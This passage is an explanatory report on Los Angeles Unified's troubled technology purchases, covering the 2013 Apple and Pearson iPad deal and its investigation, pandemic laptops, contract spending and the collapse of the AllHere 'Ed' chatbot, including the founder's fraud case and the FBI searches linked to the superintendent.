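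The limits followed the scandals but may not have resulted from them. The order of events doesn't fit very well with the idea that the district bought badly, learned its lesson and became careful. After the iPad program failed, the district gave every student a device in 2020, let teenagers use AI in 2023 and launched a chatbot in 2024. After the chatbot failed, students 13 and over could still use approved AI tools for about two more years.

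About a month after the district withdrew its chatbot, Ed, teachers' union president Cecily Myart-Cruz called for transparent discussions about the risks of AI in schools, according to LAist's *Communities demand transparency after Ed, LAUSD's AI chatbot, fails*. She also said the union welcomed technological advances, and she was not asking for a ban.

Other places without Los Angeles's history were also moving to limit technology in schools. New York announced its limits on the same day, and by April at least 17 states had passed or were considering bills to restrict technology during school hours, Langreo and Prothero reported. Many districts had pandemic laptops and frustrated parents, so those explain the timing better than an iPad deal in Los Angeles does.

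General disappointment with classroom technology probably matters more than any one scandal. In *Across the US, School Districts Wrestle With Classroom AI Policy* (Hendrix, Mills Rodrigo and Karpas, 2026), Karpas said that New York parents saw AI as "the peak of a very slow creep" of technology into classrooms. Los Angeles parents who complain about Chromebooks and learning apps may well feel the same.

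The AllHere affair may also have mattered because Carvalho left. Chalkbeat described him as an enthusiastic promoter of AI in education, and Wooden quoted him telling the board in September 2025 that schools were "not even close" to being the reason for children's screen addiction. He went on leave after the FBI search in February 2026, and the board voted for screen limits two months later. A superintendent who had promoted AI would have found it awkward to turn it off for every student. This is a guess, and the district's decision to block ChatGPT under Carvalho in 2022 is evidence against it.

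### Would the scandals justify the limits?

People with very different politics have drawn lessons from the same events. In *AllHere Chatbot Scandal Shows How Not to Deploy AI*, a commentary from the conservative Heritage Foundation, Butcher and Smith (2026) wanted schools to adopt AI deliberately, with parental consent and stronger privacy rules. When there is fraud in a school district, they prefer to let families choose other schools, including private ones, a kind of policy Ravitch has argued against for years. A school board clearly can't decide what to do about AI from the scandal alone.

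Most of the experts who commented on it gave advice about buying technology, none of which requires a ban. Rachel White, who studies superintendents at the University of Texas at Austin, told Peetz Stephens and colleagues that several people should vet a vendor and that a trusted colleague's recommendation isn't enough. Natalie Milman of George Washington University recommended testing a tool with a small group before giving it to a whole district. Hannah Quay-de la Vallee, a technologist quoted in The Markup's *California's Two Biggest School Districts Botched AI Deals* (2024), thought scrutiny should depend on how a school uses an AI tool and on the risk to students.

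The three Los Angeles episodes also contain very little evidence about learning with AI. The iPad program came years before ChatGPT, and the records contracts were for work on a data system. Only Ed was an AI tool for students, and the district withdrew it after about three months, too soon to learn whether it helped anyone.

The record is more relevant to whether parents should trust the district to choose AI tools. In the National Education Policy Center's *Sunlight is the Best Disinfectant*, Emily Cherkin, a former teacher who advises families on screen time, argued that districts should respond to the FBI search by examining all their classroom technology. She would ask whether each product is effective, safe, legal and better than a teacher, a book or pencil and paper. A district that can't answer those questions about the software it already has should be slow to add more. Los Angeles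 Unified told the New York Times that it already reviews every student platform against rigorous standards.

Distrust of the district's purchasing is mainly a reason to pause buying, but the moratorium applies to student use. A teenager can't open a free chatbot on a school laptop, while teachers can keep using AI products that the district pays for. New York addressed its purchasing problem directly with a summer freeze on new software.

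The closest equivalent in Los Angeles is the contract report that the board ordered in April. Van Gelder (2026), in *Backlash growing against tech in education*, reported that Melvoin considered oversight of contracts urgent because some popular products now include AI tools for students. This seems to be as close as any board member has come to linking the district's contracts with its AI limits. Melvoin was concerned about what the software can do now, not how the district bought iPads in 2013.

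## What happened when the district set out to buy a device for every student?

Los Angeles Unified planned to buy about 650,000 iPads and ended up with 124,421. The iPads came with an unfinished curriculum that teachers hardly used. The superintendent behind the program resigned after emails showed how closely he had worked with the winning companies before the bidding. Federal prosecutors investigated but filed no charges. The district did not give every student a device until 2020, when children needed one to attend class from home.

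### The deal with Apple and Pearson

John Deasy, then the superintendent, announced in the fall of 2012 that every student would get a tablet. He called it a civil rights issue and said poor children should have the tools that rich children already had, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. attorney won’t file charges*. There was also a practical reason. California had adopted the Common Core, a set of English and math standards shared by many states, and students would take the new state tests on computers starting in 2015.

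In March 2013 the district asked companies to bid on devices with a Common Core curriculum already installed. Thirteen did, according to *Feds Drop Investigation Into Los Angeles District Over $1 Billion iPad Purchase* (Molnar, 2017). Mark Hovatter, the facilities chief who negotiated the deal, said in *Q&A* (Herold, 2013) that the district wanted a single company to hold accountable if the parts didn't work together.

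All three bidders on the short list offered the same curriculum, from the publisher Pearson. Hovatter saw this as a consensus that Pearson's curriculum was the best. It also meant that Pearson would supply the curriculum whichever bidder won, so its earlier contacts with the district matter at least as much as Apple's.

Apple first bid $1,125 per iPad for five years. The district wanted lost and broken devices replaced for the whole period, and Hovatter said nearly all the bidders had roughly doubled their prices to cover that risk. The district then cut the contract to three years and let the two finalists, Apple and Arey Jones, bid again. Apple's price fell to $678.58. This was still well above the store price of about $499, but it included the curriculum, training and a longer warranty. Much of the saving came from buying less, since the warranty and the license for Pearson's lessons would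 now end in July 2016.

The school board approved the deal 6–0 on 18 June 2013, with little discussion. Deasy left the room because he owned 15 shares of Apple stock, worth $7,793.70. In Apple's announcement, his deputy Jaime Aquino called the iPad the best in quality and "the least expensive option" (Apple, 2013). Herold reported that the district had turned down cheaper offers from Apple that used an older iPad or included lessons from several publishers.

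The vote covered only a first phase of 47 schools. That phase cost $50 million, with $30 million for iPads and the rest for charging carts, wireless equipment, tracking and extra staff, according to THE Journal's *LAUSD Approves Phase 1 Districtwide 1:1 iPad Initiative* (2013). But Hovatter said this was not a pilot, and the district meant to reach every school by the end of 2014.

The 650,000 figure is far above the 378,000 students the district reports today, probably in part because the program included charter schools that shared district campuses.

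### Why the price ranged from $500 million to $1.3 billion

The estimates mostly differ in what they cover. The lowest was for the tablets and their software. Officials gave a figure of about $500 million when the board approved the program, and it left out the wireless networks that schools would need, according to KPCC's *Feds won't file charges after investigation of LAUSD iPad program*. (KPCC is the public radio station now called LAist.)

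The Los Angeles Times' *LAUSD launches its drive to equip every student with iPads* (2013) reported that by August 2013 the total cost was about $1 billion, half for the tablets and half for other expenses, such as a wireless network on every campus. KPCC later put the cost of equipment, software and Wi-Fi at $1.3 billion, in a summary that MPR News carried in *Crib notes for the LA School District iPad scandal*. The stories with the higher figure don't explain the extra $300 million.

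| Amount | What it covers | Cost per device |
|---|---|---|
| $500 million | 650,000 iPads with the curriculum | $769 |
| $1 billion | The same, plus networks, training and other costs | $1,538 |
| $1.3 billion | Equipment, software and Wi-Fi, by KPCC's account | $2,000 |
| $82.8 million | The 124,421 iPads the district actually bought | $665 |

The $769 in the first row nearly matches the $768 the district paid for each iPad in the first phase. The price had risen from $678 because the lower figure was based on discounts for a very large order. The Los Angeles Times' *iPads for L.A. Unified could now cost $770 each, a 14% increase* reported that the tablet came with a case, a limited three-year warranty, technical help, training, Pearson's lessons and one Apple TV for every 20 students.

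At $2,000 per device, about $1,230 would have gone to things outside that package. Comparing the full $2,000 with the store price of an iPad is misleading, because a school's wireless network also serves its other computers and should outlast the tablets. But the total did not include replacing worn-out tablets.

The district paid for almost all of this with voter-approved school construction bonds, which taxpayers would repay over about 25 years. Apple guaranteed the devices for three years. The Los Angeles Times' *Funding for L.A. Unified’s iPad program uncertain after three years* reported that the district had not settled how it would pay for the program after that. KPCC found that some voters felt misled because they had thought they were paying for classrooms to relieve overcrowding.

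The committee that oversees the bonds agreed that the district could legally use bond money to buy the devices. But it said the money could not pay for textbooks or teacher training, according to *Evaluation of the Common Core Technology Project* (Margolin, Haynes and colleagues, 2014). The district had hired 14 specialists to help schools use the iPads. Because bonds paid their salaries, they could work only with each school's leadership team, which included at most a tenth of the school's teachers. The district didn't arrange other money for the specialists until June 2014, when the first school year was over.

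### How many iPads the district bought

Molnar reported that the district had 124,421 iPads in use in February 2017 and had paid $82.8 million for them. That was about 19% of the devices in the original plan, and 6% of the $1.3 billion. The program cost more in total, because the $82.8 million leaves out carts, networks and staff.

The average price was below $768 probably because many iPads came without Pearson's lessons. KPCC reported in August 2014 that about half of the first 75,000 had them. EdWeek Market Brief's *L.A. District Demands Refund for Pearson Curriculum on Apple’s iPads* described all 120,400 iPads bought by April 2015 as loaded with Pearson courses. This is most likely a mistake, because the same article reported that only a little over 35,000 students had access to devices with the Pearson app.

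Many of the iPads were never assigned to a single student. According to LAUSD's *ITI Task Force Recommendations* (2016), programs giving each person a device had reached more than 75,000 students and 4,400 teachers, including those at schools that chose laptops. Most of the iPads outside these programs were probably on shared carts, which the district had begun sending to schools in 2014 so that students could try out the new state tests.

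### What happened in the classrooms

The first schools got their iPads in August 2013. High school students soon discovered that they could delete the security software, and with it the web filter, with two keystrokes. The Los Angeles Times reported at the time that more than 300 students had done this. Margolin and colleagues, who evaluated the program for the American Institutes for Research, a nonprofit, later put the number at 185, in three high schools.

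Either number is about 1% or less of the 30,490 students who received iPads that year, but officials stopped all of them from taking the devices home. They also took back every iPad at the three high schools. Some schools locked the devices up for the rest of the year.

Pearson's curriculum was a bigger problem than the filter. It was supposed to become the main material for English and math from kindergarten to 12th grade, but at first it had only a few sample lessons per grade. A senior administrator told a public meeting that the district would own it, but the district had only leased it for three years. A year after the purchase, many of the promised games and simulations were still missing, and the state had approved only the math courses up to eighth grade.

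The evaluators visited 245 classrooms in May 2014 and saw the Pearson app in use in one of them, for a lesson on fractions. This became the best-known fact about the program. The figure is slightly unfair because 53 of those classrooms were in schools outside the program, but excluding them still leaves only one in 192. Staff told the evaluators that lessons were missing, the app took too long to download, and students forgot their passwords, which the teacher had to sort out before class could start.

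Teachers did use the iPads for other things. The evaluators saw them in use in 48% of classrooms at the schools in the program. Device records show that 82% of student iPads were active over a month in the spring, but any iPad that had connected to the district's network counted as active. Elementary schools used the iPads most and high schools least.

The most common use of classroom technology of any kind was teaching the whole class at once. In more than half of those lessons, the technology replaced an overhead projector, so students didn't each need a tablet.

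Some teachers found better uses for the devices. Staff at one school described a class chat room where shy students began answering questions, first in writing and then aloud. English learners used speech-to-text to help them write essays, and math programs that adjusted to each child showed teachers where students were stuck. The evaluators had asked interviewees for promising practices, so these accounts don't show how common such uses were.

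Teachers got little training. Apple and Pearson gave them two or three days around the start of the school year, when most of the Pearson lessons didn't exist yet. After that, the bond rules prevented the district's own specialists from working with most teachers.

The second year went somewhat better. *Evaluation of LAUSD's Instructional Technology Initiative* (Margolin, Heppen and colleagues, 2015) found progress on networks, technical help and contact with parents. Twenty-six schools let students take devices home, with no major incidents. But some schools didn't get their devices until January or February, and 40% of elementary schools lacked the internet capacity the district considered sufficient. Students did interactive work on the devices in about a third of the classrooms. Teachers mostly used the technology as they had the year before.

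The record shows that the district managed the iPads badly and that teachers ignored the curriculum, but not whether students learned more or less with an iPad. The evaluators had planned to look at early effects on students but dropped the question because the program kept changing.

A federal review in December 2014 blamed the program's problems on the way the district was organized. Its main finding, quoted by the blogger smf (2015), was that Los Angeles had no one in charge of classroom technology across the district and no plan, goals or measures of success for it. Margolin and colleagues described much the same problem inside the district, where other offices ran Common Core training without mentioning the iPads and some of their projects worked against the program.

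### The emails and Deasy's resignation

On 22 August 2014, KPCC published emails showing that Deasy had begun meeting with Pearson and Apple nearly a year before the district invited bids. Gilbertson (2014) reported that the talks covered technical support and prices of about $160 million over five years. Deasy had lunch with Pearson's chief executive, Marjorie Scardino, in May 2012 and wrote afterward that he looked forward to working together. He also personally pitched Apple on a partnership with Pearson.

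Aquino, the deputy in charge of instruction, was an executive at a Pearson affiliate before he joined the district. He emailed Pearson that "we would have to make sure that your bid is the lowest one." He later told the Los Angeles Times that he was only explaining how bidding works. The emails also show that he had doubts about the plan's cost, its timing and whether schools were ready, which makes it less likely that he was acting only in Pearson's interest. Judy Codding, a Pearson sales representative, wrote that she didn't see why the district needed to ask for competing bids.

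In a more damaging KPCC story a week later, Gilbertson (2014) reported that some of the officials who scored the bids had received iPads from Pearson, met one of its software executives and attended a weekend sales pitch. Deasy had said that the early conversations concerned a small pilot project and did not affect the bidding. The sales pitch was probably a training session that KPCC described elsewhere, held for 50 employees at a poolside resort and subsidized by Pearson's charitable foundation.

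A committee led by board member Monica Ratliff was finishing its own review. It had heard more than 27 hours of presentations over ten months (Cavanagh, 2014, *L.A. School iPad Deal With Apple, Pearson Critiqued in Board Report*). The committee concluded that the first set of bidding rules seemed to fit Apple and Pearson's products rather than needs the district had demonstrated. It also found that officials changed important rules after most competitors were no longer in the bidding. The cut in the contract from five years to three looks like one of those changes, since only the two finalists could submit a price for the shorter term. Molnar noted that the review also found many of the officials' choices sensible for a project of that size and pace.

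Deasy suspended the contract in late August and said the district would invite new bids. He denied any wrongdoing, called the criticism political and said, "Of course I talk to people." In a 2 September memo to the board (LAUSD, 2014), he defended the program as a way to align teaching with the Common Core.

His defense has some merit. A superintendent planning a purchase this large should talk to suppliers, and he stepped aside when his staff formally scored the bids. But the released records show little or no contact with competing companies, and the pilot project before the vote tested only iPads. Talking to one bidder at length about price and specifications gives that bidder an advantage, even if nobody intends it.

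Deasy resigned under pressure in October 2014. Education Week (2014) reported that the board voted 4–3 that month to keep an investigation report on the program confidential.

### How the program ended

A federal grand jury subpoenaed the district's bidding records in November 2014. In December, FBI agents took 20 boxes of documents from district headquarters. Deasy's successor, Ramon Cortines, canceled the Apple contract the next day, according to Favot (2017), in *Federal inquiry into LAUSD’s iPad program ends with no charges*.

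Cortines still had to decide whether to buy every student a different device. In February 2015, he announced that the district couldn't afford a computer for every student (Herold, 2015, *L.A. Shifts Gears Over Computers-for-All-Students Policy*).

On 13 April 2015, the district's lawyer wrote to Apple that the district was "extremely dissatisfied" with Pearson's work and wanted a refund for lessons it couldn't use. According to an internal memo, only two of 69 schools were still trying to use the Pearson app regularly, and staff had spent thousands of hours on its technical problems. Pearson acknowledged "challenges with the initial adoption" but stood by its performance.

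Reports differ on who paid. Cavanagh (2015) described a tentative settlement of $6.4 million, with $4.2 million from Apple and a $2.2 million credit from Lenovo. Molnar wrote that Pearson had agreed to pay $6.45 million. The two reports almost certainly describe the same settlement. Pearson was a subcontractor, so the district had to make its claim against Apple, which sold it the iPads, even though the complaint was about Pearson's lessons.

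The settlement was large compared with what Pearson had earned from the first schools, though small next to the $82.8 million for the tablets. The Ratliff committee found that Pearson received $150 to $300 of the $768 paid for each iPad. For the 30,000 iPads in the first phase, that is $4.5 million to $9 million.

### Did anyone allege payoffs?

The main allegation was that officials had favored Apple and Pearson in the bidding, not bribery. The Los Angeles Times wrote in 2017 that no evidence had emerged that Deasy or Aquino gained financially from the choice. Both men denied wrongdoing and said their contacts with the companies were legal and meant to get students the best products and prices.

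About 50 employees received iPads and subsidized resort training, the closest thing to payments in the published record. Accepting them was plainly a bad idea for people who would later score the bids, but a free tablet at a training session is far from a payoff in the usual sense. Deasy's Apple shares were public knowledge, and he sat out the vote. An internal report also included questions about whether members of the bid panel had disclosed their own Apple stock early enough, according to *No Criminal Charges Amid Controversy Over LAUSD iPad Contract* (Davis, 2014).

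County and federal prosecutors each looked at the contract:

- The Los Angeles County district attorney's office reviewed a complaint and closed its file in March 2014 without charges. This was five months before KPCC published the emails, so the decision says little about them.
- The US attorney's office closed its investigation in February 2017, also without charges. It had the emails and the seized documents. It gave no reason for its decision, and the targets of the investigation never became public.

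*iPadGate* (Gilbertson, 2014) reported that the district's inspector general had also missed the emails in a first inquiry and reopened that inquiry after KPCC's story.

The federal decision matters most because those investigators had the fullest evidence. It doesn't mean that the bidding was fair, since a process can favor one company without anyone committing a provable crime. But nobody faced charges over the iPads, and Ravitch's phrase about payoffs by vendors doesn't describe this program well.

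### The devices every student got in 2020

Many Los Angeles students still shared computers in 2017. When schools across the country moved online in March 2020, they rushed to find devices for children at home, and the district quickly had to provide a device for every student, which it had earlier decided it couldn't afford. By the start of the 2021–22 school year, 96% of American public schools said they had given devices to students who needed them, according to *Techlash grows in education* (Gecker, 2026).

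Money was less of an obstacle during the pandemic than in 2015. Langreo and Prothero reported that federal relief funds helped districts pay for devices, so they didn't have to rely on construction bonds. The $82.8 million for iPads is an older total that excludes the pandemic devices.

Districts also have to pay to repair and replace the devices they buy. The school district in Fresno, California, spends $4 million a year repairing and replacing laptops, and has told its 40,000 elementary students to return the ones they took home. Los Angeles has several times as many students, so it probably spent much more on repairs when every child had a device.

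Once schools reopened, the devices became a distraction. Katie Pace, a member of Schools Beyond Screens, told Gecker that her eighth-grade daughter watched YouTube on her school Chromebook on the bus and spent hours a day on music, makeup tutorials and cat videos. Anna Soffer, who teaches sixth grade in Los Angeles, said she competes with Minecraft for her students' attention but has to use laptops for some activities.

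Much the same happened in the fall of 2013, when students looked for entertainment as soon as the filter was gone. Officials took those iPads away within weeks. After 2020, homework, tests and textbooks were on the laptops, so taking the laptops away would have meant replacing those too. The district did not seriously try until its screen-time policy of June 2026.

### The contract review and the union's $1.6 billion

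As of early December 2026, it isn't clear whether the district has finished the review of classroom technology contracts that the board ordered in April, or what it found. The best public figures still come from the teachers' union, which got them through public records requests.

United Teachers Los Angeles, the teachers' union, says the district has committed $1.6 billion to outside technology companies since 2022. It cited the figure in *Carvalho Tries to Distract From Billions Committed to Outside Contractors*, published in February 2026 during a contract dispute, to argue that the district could afford to meet the union's demands.

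*Venture Capital and Private Equity Dominate LAUSD Contracts* (Creeks, 2026) gave a fuller account in April, using the union's data. Creeks did the analysis for the Private Equity Stakeholder Project, a group critical of private equity. The $1.6 billion is the value of active technology contracts that the district approved after September 2022. That is 72% of the value of all its active technology contracts, which would therefore total about $2.2 billion.

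The $1.6 billion that news reports have called "education technology" covers every kind of technology vendor, not just those selling learning apps. Creeks counts $297 million in new commitments since 2022 for digital teaching tools, less than a fifth as much. The rest probably includes things like networks, security and office systems, which a school district would need even if its students had no laptops.

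The figure also measures commitments, not spending. Some contracts run for years, and the district may not use all the money, but it can also spend more than it first committed. Creeks reports that Amplify, which sells reading, math and science programs, had received $225 million, while the district's commitments to it were $164 million.

Amplify received 85% of the $265 million that, by Creeks's count, the district paid to teaching-tool companies backed by venture capital or private equity. Its programs include printed books and science kits, so some of that money probably didn't buy software. The district paid Amira, the AI reading tutor, about $2.1 million. Canceling every small app on Creeks's list would save less than a modest cut to the Amplify contract.

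Creeks starts the count in September 2022 because, after a ransomware attack that month, then-superintendent Alberto Carvalho received emergency power to sign contracts without competitive bids. Creeks doesn't say that the district awarded all $1.6 billion this way, and gives no figure for how many of the contracts used the emergency power. The district still put some contracts out to bid, since it says it chose the developer of its chatbot, Ed, that way in 2023.

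That breakdown would be one of the most useful things the district's review could publish. The iPad contract went through competitive bidding with 13 companies and still ended in an FBI investigation, so the review should also identify who wrote the requirements for each large contract and which companies they had talked to first.

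## What went wrong with the district's own chatbot, Ed?

Los Angeles Unified hired a small startup, AllHere, to build a chatbot far more complicated than anything the company had made. AllHere ran out of money less than three months after the launch in March 2024, and the district switched the chatbot off. By then the district had paid AllHere about $3 million. Federal prosecutors later charged AllHere's founder with defrauding investors, and she pleaded not guilty. In February 2026 the FBI searched the home of superintendent Alberto Carvalho. He denies wrongdoing, and prosecutors do not appear to have charged him as of early December.

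### What Ed was meant to do

Ed was the name of both a chatbot, drawn as a smiling yellow sun, and the website it was part of. The website put a student's records, assignments, grades, study recommendations and mental health referrals behind a single login, according to the Los Angeles Times' *LAUSD shelves its hyped AI chatbot to help students* (2024). A parent could ask for a child's math grade, and the chatbot would look it up.

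Besides using Ed as a help desk, the district hoped it would improve students' academic skills, emotional development and attendance, Education Week (2024) reported. At the launch, Carvalho gave the example of a girl named Maria. Ed would tell her she was falling behind in reading, and one click would take her to a program that could help.

To do this, the software had to collect each child's information from several district databases, including the one that tracks special education services. It sent the question and the child's information to a Microsoft AI service connected to ChatGPT, with instructions to answer in words a third-grader could understand. Keierleber (2024) described this in *Whistleblower*, drawing on the contract and on source code that a former engineer gave to The 74, an education news site.

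Connecting the databases was probably harder than building the chatbot. Michael Feldstein, an education technology specialist, called that work "the well-known hard part of edtech" in EdSurge's *An Education Chatbot Company Collapsed. Where Did the Student Data Go?* (2024). He saw no evidence that AllHere had done it before and guessed that it could cost ten times what AllHere was being paid.

### How AllHere won the contract

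Joanna Smith-Griffin, a former Boston charter school teacher, founded AllHere in 2016 at a Harvard startup incubator. Its first product gave teachers lists of students who were likely to miss a lot of school, but teachers told her the lists weren't much help. The company then switched to automated text messages that nudged parents about attendance. This was still its main business when Los Angeles asked companies to bid on Ed in February 2023.

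The district says it received several bids. A spokesperson said it picked AllHere because the company was "most aligned" with its vision and was "an established educational technology company" (Keierleber, 2024, *The key investors who once touted L.A. Schools' failed $6M AI chatbot*). AllHere was fairly well established in attendance messages, but that is a much simpler product. It is unclear who else bid or how the district scored the offers. Carvalho has denied any personal involvement in the choice.

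The contract was worth up to $6 million over five years. AllHere worked as a consultant, so the district owned the chatbot and would earn a 2% royalty if other school districts used it. The district had paid about half of the money by June 2024, before Ed had run for a full school year. These payments left the district with little to withhold if the product failed, though software does cost more to build than to run.

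AllHere also depended heavily on Los Angeles. Keierleber (2024), in *Ed tech startup behind L.A. schools' failed $6M AI chatbot*, reported that bankruptcy records show gross revenue of $2.4 million in 2023 and about $587,000 in the part of 2024 before the company filed. The total, about $3 million, is almost exactly what Los Angeles says it paid. Other districts also paid AllHere, and companies don't always record revenue when the money arrives, but Los Angeles must have supplied most of the company's income.

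### What students and parents got

The district introduced Ed on 20 March 2024 in a high school gym, with balloons, a DJ and a person dressed as the sun. Students at a side table typed in questions and got answers that the Los Angeles Times called "rather boilerplate but potentially helpful."

A photograph published with Blume's *Carvalho Resigns as L.A. Unified Superintendent Amid Federal Investigation* (2026) shows a 10-year-old using Ed at the event. The district's agreement required students under 13 to promise not to use AI tools. It made no exception for products the district had commissioned, though officials may have thought Ed didn't count.

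About 1,000 students had tested Ed before the launch. The district then opened it to another 55,000 for the rest of the school year. WLRN (2026), a public radio station in Miami, reported that these students were at 100 schools. Everyone else was supposed to get it by the start of the next school year. The $3 million comes to about $54 for each student who had access, though some of that money paid for the website, which outlasted the chatbot.

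Ed answered only questions it recognized, and for others it might reply "Ask your teacher." AllHere also supplied human moderators to oversee it. These are sensible precautions with children, but they made Ed much more limited than the personal assistant Carvalho was describing at conferences that spring.

### The collapse of AllHere

On 14 June 2024, 86 days after the launch, AllHere furloughed most of its staff of about 50. District officials said they first learned that day that the company was in trouble, and that they turned the chatbot off immediately. The shutdown date is based only on the district's account. *L.A. schools probe charges its hyped, now-defunct AI chatbot misused student data* reports that The 74 asked for documents to confirm the date and got no response (Keierleber, 2024).

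At first the district expected another company to buy AllHere and keep Ed running. Instead, AllHere filed in August for Chapter 7 bankruptcy, in which a court-appointed trustee sells a company's assets and the company closes. AllHere had very little to sell, with $18,000 in savings and a $500 laptop that had belonged to Smith-Griffin, who had not given the company the password. Toby Jackson, the former chief technology officer, acknowledged at a hearing in September that AllHere had not met its obligations to Los Angeles and could not collect the remaining $2.88 million.

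The district kept the website, where families could still find the same information by clicking through menus and needed only one login. It also owned the chatbot and said it would restore it once people were again available to oversee it, but it doesn't appear to have done so. Of the ten school districts that still had contracts with AllHere when it went bankrupt, only Weehawken, New Jersey, had wanted the Los Angeles chatbot, so the royalties were never likely to be large.

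In a July 2024 statement, the district said it had "achieved its goal of developing a product that provided individualized learning pathways." That is generous, because the district had promised families a chatbot that could guide a child's education, and a single login, though useful, can't do that.

### The engineer's warnings about student data

Chris Whiteley was AllHere's senior director of software engineering until the company laid him off in April 2024. He said he had warned the district, its inspector general and state education officials that Ed mishandled student data, and that none of them replied.

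Whiteley told Keierleber that the product worked, but "it worked by cheating." His main complaint was that Ed sent students' personal information to the language model with every question, even when the question didn't require it. A user who typed only "Hello" got back the student's grades and progress toward graduation. If a mother of ten asked about her youngest son's class schedule, the software processed data about all ten children. Whiteley also said that outside companies logged the data and that seven out of eight requests went to servers abroad, in countries including Japan, Sweden and Canada.

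Security specialists try to have software collect and send only the personal information a task needs, because hackers could steal any extra copy. In its AI bulletin, issued the month after Ed's launch, the district told staff and students not to put confidential information into AI tools. If Whiteley is right, Ed was automatically sending such information to them.

The district answered that AllHere needed its written consent to store student data outside the United States. This didn't quite address the complaint, since a server can process a question without storing it. But Tony Aguilar, a senior district administrator, told the Los Angeles Times that the conduct Whiteley described would violate the contract. Carvalho said AllHere had denied the allegations.

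Whiteley had lost his job at AllHere and described his treatment there as abusive, so he had reason to think badly of the company. His source code makes the claims about what data Ed sent, and where, more believable than his word alone would, but it doesn't show that anyone stole the data. Hackers obtained other Los Angeles student records that spring through Snowflake, a cloud storage company, but the district said its investigation had found no connection to Ed.

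The inspector general's staff interviewed Whiteley on 2 July 2024, the day after his account became public. The teachers' union wanted the district to hire outside lawyers to investigate, LAist reported. Carvalho proposed a task force to examine the data and how the district had chosen AllHere. Ding and Watson's *2 years after $3 million deal with bankrupt chatbot firm* (2026) reported that there had been no public announcement about the task force's work by March 2026. The inspector general's findings don't appear to be public either.

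### The fraud case against AllHere's founder

The FBI arrested Smith-Griffin in North Carolina on 19 November 2024, on charges of securities fraud, wire fraud and aggravated identity theft. In a statement titled *CEO Of Artificial Intelligence Startup Company Charged With Defrauding Investors*, the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York alleges that she gave investors false figures about AllHere from November 2020 until it collapsed. The table compares what she allegedly told investors in the spring of 2021 with what prosecutors say was true.

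| | Alleged claim to investors | Actual position, according to prosecutors |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue in 2020 | About $3.7 million | About $11,000 |
| Cash on hand | About $2.5 million | About $494,000 |
| Large customers | New York City and Atlanta schools, among others | No contract with either |

Prosecutors say that Smith-Griffin obtained nearly $10 million from investors this way and sought another $35 million from a private equity firm, which decided not to invest. They allege that she spent some of the money on her wedding and a down payment for a house. *Feds Charge Once-Lauded AllHere AI Founder in $10M Scheme to Defraud Investors* (Keierleber, 2024) reports that the indictment also accuses her of moving at least $600,000 from AllHere's accounts to her own between 2017 and 2024, mostly in transfers of under $10,000.

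The identity theft charge probably comes from how the alleged scheme was exposed. An investor who had noticed that AllHere's figures didn't match was on a video call with the company's outside financial consultant when an email about nonexistent contracts arrived, apparently from the consultant. The consultant denied sending it, Gizmodo reported. Prosecutors say Smith-Griffin had set up a fake email address in the consultant's name.

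The alleged victims are AllHere's investors. The school district lost money when the company failed, but Smith-Griffin is not charged with defrauding the district or paying anyone to win its contract. If the figures in the charges are right, AllHere had almost no income in 2020, about two years before the district asked for bids.

Smith-Griffin has pleaded not guilty. The two fraud charges each carry up to 20 years in prison, and the identity theft charge carries a mandatory two years. In April 2025 she was in talks with prosecutors to resolve the case, according to a letter listed on Law360's *USA v. Smith-Griffin* page. By February 2026 the court had repeatedly postponed her hearings, Government Technology reported. As of early December 2026, there appears to be no public report of a changed plea, a trial or a sentence.

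### The FBI searches and Carvalho's resignation

Ed's failure embarrassed Carvalho, but the school board unanimously gave him a new four-year contract in September 2025, ten months after Smith-Griffin's arrest.

On 25 February 2026, FBI agents searched Carvalho's home, the district's headquarters and a house in Florida. Two days later, the board voted 7–0 to put him on paid leave. He made his first public statement in March, through his lawyers, who said he had always acted "within the bounds of the law." They also said prosecutors had presented no evidence that he broke federal law, and asked the board to reinstate him.

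He resigned on 21 June instead. His letter did not mention the searches directly and said that schools should be able to focus on students "without distraction." The board had been planning to vote on firing him for cause, according to letters Dale reported on in August. His contract guaranteed at least 12 months' pay if the board dismissed him without cause, so the stated reason for a firing could have greatly changed what the district owed him.

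### Debra Kerr and the $630,000 commission

WLRN's *Broward home searched by FBI as part of Carvalho probe* (2026) reported that the Florida house belongs to Debra Kerr, who sells education technology to school districts and used to represent AllHere. Kerr has known Carvalho since at least 2010, when he ran the Miami schools and she worked for the publisher Pearson. Her son Richard joined AllHere in 2022. He told Keierleber that he had pitched the chatbot to Los Angeles officials and that his mother "had a lot to do with" the deal.

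Kerr's own statements in the bankruptcy case are the best evidence of her role. At the September 2024 hearing, she told the trustee that AllHere owed her $630,000 for helping to close the Los Angeles contract and that she had never received any commission. This made her the company's largest creditor. Jackson testified that he had no invoices to support the debt and wasn't sure what it covered.

Kerr said the commission was a percentage of sales. The $630,000 would be 10.5% of the full $6 million contract, or 21% of what the district paid. Companies often pay salespeople this way, and a commission is not evidence of a bribe. But this one gave someone with a long connection to the superintendent a large stake in the district's choice of vendor, and it is unclear whether the officials who scored the bids knew about it.

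The month Ed launched, AllHere also hired the firm of a former member of Carvalho's cabinet to advise its own managers and senior district leaders. The firm says AllHere never paid it and owes it $30,500, according to bankruptcy filings. The former cabinet member did not respond to WLRN's requests for comment.

### What investigators have not disclosed

Most of what is known about the FBI's interest in Carvalho comes from unnamed sources. The FBI confirmed the searches but not their purpose, and the sworn statements it used to get the warrants are sealed.

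*LAUSD Superintendent Carvalho Breaks Silence on FBI Raid of His Home, Office* (Blume, Winton and Mejia, 2026) cites unnamed sources who said the warrant concerned AllHere. This is probably right, because several people had read the warrant and the third search was at Kerr's house. Sources also said that Carvalho, not the district, was a focus of the investigation, and that it involved financial issues.

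Other reported details are harder to check. Two sources said at least one person connected with AllHere's dealings was cooperating with prosecutors. Others said a grand jury had issued subpoenas in Miami for records from the school district's inspector general and a nonprofit foundation Carvalho had overseen there. In 2020, that inspector general had examined a $1.57 million donation to the foundation from a company with a pending school contract, and found no violation of state or district ethics policies but said the donation created an appearance of impropriety.

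If the subpoenas are real, the FBI may be looking at more than one chatbot contract, but they don't show that it has found a crime. PBS NewsHour's *Los Angeles schools superintendent resigns after FBI search* (2026) reported in June that authorities had not publicly accused Carvalho of a crime.

That same month, Blume wrote that prosecutors had charged neither Carvalho nor Kerr, who has not responded to interview requests. As of early December 2026, neither appears to have been charged, and there appears to be no announcement that the investigation has ended. The earlier FBI inquiry into the district's iPad contract took more than two years and closed without charges, so a long silence is weak evidence of how this one will end.

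### What specialists would have done differently

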